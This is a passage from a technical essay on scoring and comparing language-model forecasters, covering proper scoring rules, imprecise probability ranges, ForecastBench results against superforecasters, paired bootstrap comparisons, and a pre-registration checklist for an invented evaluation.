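- Ask every model for probabilities as well, and compare Brier scores.
- Reduce every answer to the coarsest form, here the list of outcomes above 20%, and charge 1 for each listed outcome and 5 for a miss.
- Score the decisions that the answers lead to. The analyst in the section on sets spends an hour preparing for each candidate and eight hours catching up after a surprise, so it makes sense to prepare for any candidate above 12.5%.

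The table gives expected results, and lower is better in every column.

| Answer | Brier score of the probabilities | Loss as a set | Analyst's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, full distribution | 0.655 | 3.25 | 3.8 |
| Model 2, {A, B} | 0.655 | 3.25 | 4.0 |
| Model 3, a term for each outcome | 0.655 | 3.25 | 4.0 |
| Model 4, less accurate distribution | 0.683 | 3.25 | 4.0 |

Asking for probabilities is the best way to compare the models' beliefs. With this method, the three models with the same beliefs tie, and Model 4 comes last. But the method favors models that are good with numbers, and a reader of Model 3's words never sees those numbers. A model could state excellent probabilities and still choose the wrong words, so the evaluator should also score the original answers.

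Reducing every forecast to the coarsest form favors crude forecasters. Model 4 ties with the others because its errors don't move any outcome across the 20% line. The threshold also has to be chosen in advance to match a boundary between likelihood terms. The method works here because 20% is a boundary in ICD 203. With a threshold of 30%, the term "unlikely" (20 to 45%) wouldn't show whether B belonged on the list.

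Scoring answers by the decisions they lead to favors answers whose form suits the decision. From Model 1's probabilities, the analyst can work out that they should prepare for A, B and C. The answers from Models 2 and 3 don't separate C from D, so the analyst needs four hours on average whether they prepare for both, for neither or for one at random. If Model 2's instructions had set the threshold at 12.5%, it would have listed {A, B, C} and tied with Model 1. A user who had to back a single candidate would rank the answers differently. Model 3's terms rank A highest, and A has a 50% chance of being correct, while a random pick from Model 2's set {A, B} has a 37.5% chance.

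*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a general version in which the forecaster receives a fixed share of the user's payoff. No report has a better expected result than an honest one, because the user acts on the report. But the score is strictly proper only if every change in belief changes the user's best action, which isn't true of the analyst's choice.

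### Probabilities given as ranges

A model may also answer with a range of probabilities, such as "60 to 80%". This differs from a likelihood tier because the model chooses both ends, and from a range of prices because nobody later observes the event's probability. If the model has rounded a single belief, the evaluator can score the midpoint. Scoring is harder when the model has no single belief, for example because one weather station's data suggest 60% and another's suggest 80%.

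The interval score, which works for prices, fails here. Suppose the evaluator counts the outcome as 1 or 0 and applies the version for 80% ranges. "60 to 80%" then scores 2.2 if the event happens and 6.2 if it doesn't, while "0 to 100%" scores 1 either way. (Lower is better.)

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, begin with a lenient rule that scores a range by the squared error of its upper end if the event happens and of its lower end if it doesn't. "0 to 100%" then gets a perfect 0, so the rule needs a penalty for width. If the penalty equals the width, "25 to 75%" scores 0.5625 and a plain 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so forecasters would have no reason to give the range.

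A smaller penalty for width creates a different problem. If the penalty is a quarter of the width, "25 to 75%" scores 0.1875 whether or not the event happens, while "40 to 60%" and "10 to 90%" both score 0.21. A forecaster whose honest range is either of the last two would get a better score by reporting "25 to 75%".

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, single-number score can be strictly proper for probability ranges. Comparing "60 to 80%" with an exact 70% shows why. The exact forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

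- If the range scores 0.10 and 0.50, the exact 70% is better in both cases, so there is no reason to give the range.
- If the range scores 0.08 and 0.48, a forecaster who believes exactly 70% expects 0.20 from giving the range and 0.21 from the honest answer. The score then no longer rewards honest exact probabilities.

Any other pair of scores has one of these problems, though perhaps with an exact probability other than 70%. Singh and colleagues prove a stronger version. If an honest range must do at least as well as any other report under every probability inside it, the only scores that qualify give every forecast the same result.

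### Ways around the impossibility

Seidenfeld and colleagues respond by using two scores. The first depends only on the lower end of the range, x, and is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. The second depends only on the upper end, y, and is 1 + (1 − y)² if the event happens and y² if it doesn't. The second score is used only when two reports tie on the first.

This rule suits a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected score over the range. The extra 1 in the first score makes the lowest probability the worst case. For a forecaster with a range of 60 to 80%, the worst expected score is 0.64 when x is 60% and 0.65 when x is 50% or 70%, so reporting the true lower end, 60%, is best. The second score works the same way for the upper end.

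Adding the two scores together would bring back the original problem, because "0 to 100%" would always score 2 and "50%" would always score 1.5. Comparing the first scores and using the second only to break ties also ranks models poorly. Two models' average first scores will almost never tie, so the upper ends of their ranges would almost never affect which model came first.

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) scores each forecast with a single number and accepts that some forecasters may answer dishonestly as a result. It treats a forecast as a statement of which bets the forecaster would take. A forecaster who says "60 to 80%" would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, would sell one for 80 cents or more, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. The score penalizes the forecaster for taking losing bets and for turning down winning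 ones.

Consider a simple version with one bet at every price, where a lost cent counts three times as much as a cent of missed profit. A forecaster who believes exactly 70% then does best by reporting a range of about 44 to 88%. If losses and missed profits count equally, that forecaster should report 70%, but so should one whose actual belief is a range centered on 70%. The evaluator's weights therefore affect how wide a range forecasters report.

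Konek argues that this can be useful, since a nervous forecaster may give ranges too wide to help anyone. He also points out that training a neural network requires a continuous score. But he describes the theory as "still in its infancy", and his construction for three outcomes relies on two unproved conjectures.

Singh and colleagues have the user choose a point in the forecaster's range at random. The user announces beforehand how they will draw the point, but draws it only after the forecaster has reported. If the draw lands a quarter of the way up "60 to 80%", the user acts on 65% and pays the forecaster according to the result. Because any point in the range could be drawn, a forecaster with that range has a reason to report both ends correctly.

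The scheme works only if the forecaster treats whichever point is drawn as its own belief. If the point is drawn uniformly from the range and scored with the Brier score, the range's expected score is the midpoint's score plus one-twelfth of the squared width, whatever the outcome. For "60 to 80%", this adds 0.003, so a forecaster who cares only about its average score should report 70% instead.

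*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) derives the range differently, from the single probabilities the forecaster would be willing to submit under an ordinary proper score. If the forecaster accepts any number that is best under at least one of its probabilities, the answers reveal the whole set. If it follows the cautious rule instead, it gives only one number, which under the Brier score is the point in the range closest to 50%, so 60% for "60 to 80%". The method doesn't score the range, so a range that is far too wide receives no penalty.

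For now, the safest approach is to ask for one probability and score that, with the range as an unscored extra. If the ranges already exist, the evaluator can score their midpoints and report the average width separately. The evaluator can also score a range itself if it refers to something observable. For example, the evaluator could ask for an 80% range for the event's market price a month later and apply the interval score to the answer.

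### The same questions for everyone

Forecasters who answered different questions are hard to compare. In ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and newer language models answered later questions. Half of each question set comes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these questions, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's squared error from the forecaster's squared error.

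*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, because adjusting scores can't replace comparing forecasters directly on the same questions. Dominus did check whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of market questions, and estimates that the mix changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

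ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight gives 100% and always answering 50% gives 50%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, but this isn't the percentage of the time the forecaster was right.

The index isn't a proper score. On a single question, it equals the probability given to the outcome that happened, and the first section showed that such a score rewards exaggeration. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper but corrected this in March 2026. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is close to the honest one.

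The evaluator must average the Brier scores before converting the result to an index. Suppose one model is off by 50 percentage points on each of two questions, and another is off by 10 and 80. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.25 against 0.325. Converting each question's score to an index and then averaging would put the second ahead, 55% to 50%.

Index figures from different dates may not be comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench adds the market's average squared error over all resolved questions to each adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by 37%.

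### Baselines and missing answers

The baseline should use whatever information the model was given. Li and colleagues gave their models only the text of each Polymarket question, so a base rate is a suitable minimum. They calculated it from the outcomes of the test questions, which no forecaster could have known in advance. This makes the baseline slightly too strong, because no other constant forecast would have had a better Brier score on those questions.

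ForecastBench puts a market price in the prompt, so its baseline should be a forecaster who copies that price. Dominus calculates that copying would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. The median score of ForecastBench's own test models was worse, at 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The test slightly favored the market, because it used a market price ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

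Missing answers can change a ranking. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave readable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 later questions. Its Brier score on those was 0.189, third among the four Claude models. Using the base rate for the missing answers would worsen its score to about 0.195 and put it last.

ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts as 50% and lists only models that answer at least 95% of the questions. Turtel and colleagues used the logarithmic score in training and gave unreadable answers −8. The worst readable answer gets about −6.9, so a model couldn't gain by giving an unreadable one.

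### Paired differences

To compare two models, the evaluator should look at the difference between their scores on each question. Li and colleagues did this with a paired bootstrap:

1. For each question that both models answered, subtract one model's squared error from the other's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the questions, allowing repeats, and calculate the average again.
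4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Looking at each model's interval separately can hide a real difference. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap, but the paired difference of 0.009 in favor of the older model was statistically significant. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions were sampled, and that affects both models alike. Across the models, squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, pairing makes the interval for the difference about 38% narrower.

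When a sample is small, even a large difference in scores may be due to chance. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, tested a forecasting method on 24 questions. The Brier score improved from 0.282 to 0.214, but the interval for the paired difference included zero. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, an evaluator needs about 860 independent questions to estimate the mean difference with a margin of error of 0.01.

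Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose questions come in groups of ten, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. Then 1,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 270 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Drawing whole groups in step 3, instead of single questions, accounts for this. Turtel and colleagues similarly sampled five forecasts for each question and kept all five together in every draw, so that the 4,825 forecasts weren't treated as independent.

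### Why the choice of proper score matters

The same report is best in expectation under every strictly proper score, but different scores can penalize the same error by different amounts. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every such score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of the losses from acting at different probability thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it is a reasonable choice when the evaluator doesn't know what decisions users face.

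These weights can affect what a model learns. Turtel and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 5% to 10% improves the logarithmic score 6.6 times as much as raising it from 45% to 50%, but improves the Brier score only 1.8 times as much. With limited training, the logarithmic score therefore pushes a model more strongly away from extreme errors.

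Turtel and colleagues compared models trained under five scoring rules, and the first section gives their calibration and AUC figures. They also used a statistical model to divide each trained model's improvement into three parts: less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), more information about the outcomes, and less noise (random variation unrelated to the outcomes). Brier training increased information the most but hardly reduced noise, while logarithmic training reduced noise the most.

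When they repeated these two conditions with three random seeds, the small differences in overall accuracy depended on the seed, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The evidence still comes from one base model and one set of questions. The trained models' average answer length also ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens, so the scoring rule may not explain all the differences.

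Noise matters less to a user who can average several answers, and more to one who bases a decision directly on a single answer. The choice of score can decide which model an evaluator ranks first. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648 against 0.1653 for the model trained on the logarithmic score), and the model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score (−0.513 against −0.519). An evaluator who chose the score after seeing these results could have put either model first.

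### What to publish before any question resolves

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways, which makes tests on past events hard to trust. Using questions that are still open avoids most of this problem and lets the evaluator publish every rule before anyone knows the results.

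The checklist below is for an invented comparison of five language models on elections and appointments.

| What to fix | Choice in this evaluation |
|---|---|
| Questions | 500 questions, each with four named candidates, exactly one of whom will win. All resolve between 1 February and 30 April 2027. |
| Forecast date and information | Every model answers on 20 January 2027 with the same search tool. The prompt contains no market prices, and the evaluator removes them from the search results. |
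| Form of the answer | A probability for each candidate, adding up to 1. In separate runs, a list of every candidate above 20%, and an ICD 203 term for each candidate. |
| Main score | Brier score summed over the four candidates, from 0 (best) to 2. |
| Other scores | Logarithmic score, with probabilities below 0.001 counted as 0.001. For lists, 1 per name and 5 for a miss. For terms, the penalties at the six ICD 203 boundaries. |
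| Conversions | If a model gives a range, take the midpoint, then rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1. |
| Baseline | 60% for an incumbent and 13.3% for each rival, from results in 2016 to 2025. If there is no incumbent, 25% each. |
| Missing or unreadable answers | One retry, then the baseline forecast. Publish the number for each model. |
| Unclear outcomes | Two judges who haven't seen the forecasts decide. If they disagree, the question is void for every model. |
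| Related questions | Questions that depend on the same election or decision form one group. The evaluator publishes the groups with the questions. |
| Main comparison | Each model against the baseline, using paired differences and 10,000 bootstrap draws of whole groups. Five 99% intervals keep the chance of any false positive to about 5%. |
| Expected precision | About 300 groups and a standard deviation of 0.20 in a pilot give a margin of error of 0.03. Smaller differences count as unresolved. |
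| Records | Publish the prompts, model versions and scoring code in advance, with a dated fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the answers. Release the answers when the last question resolves. |
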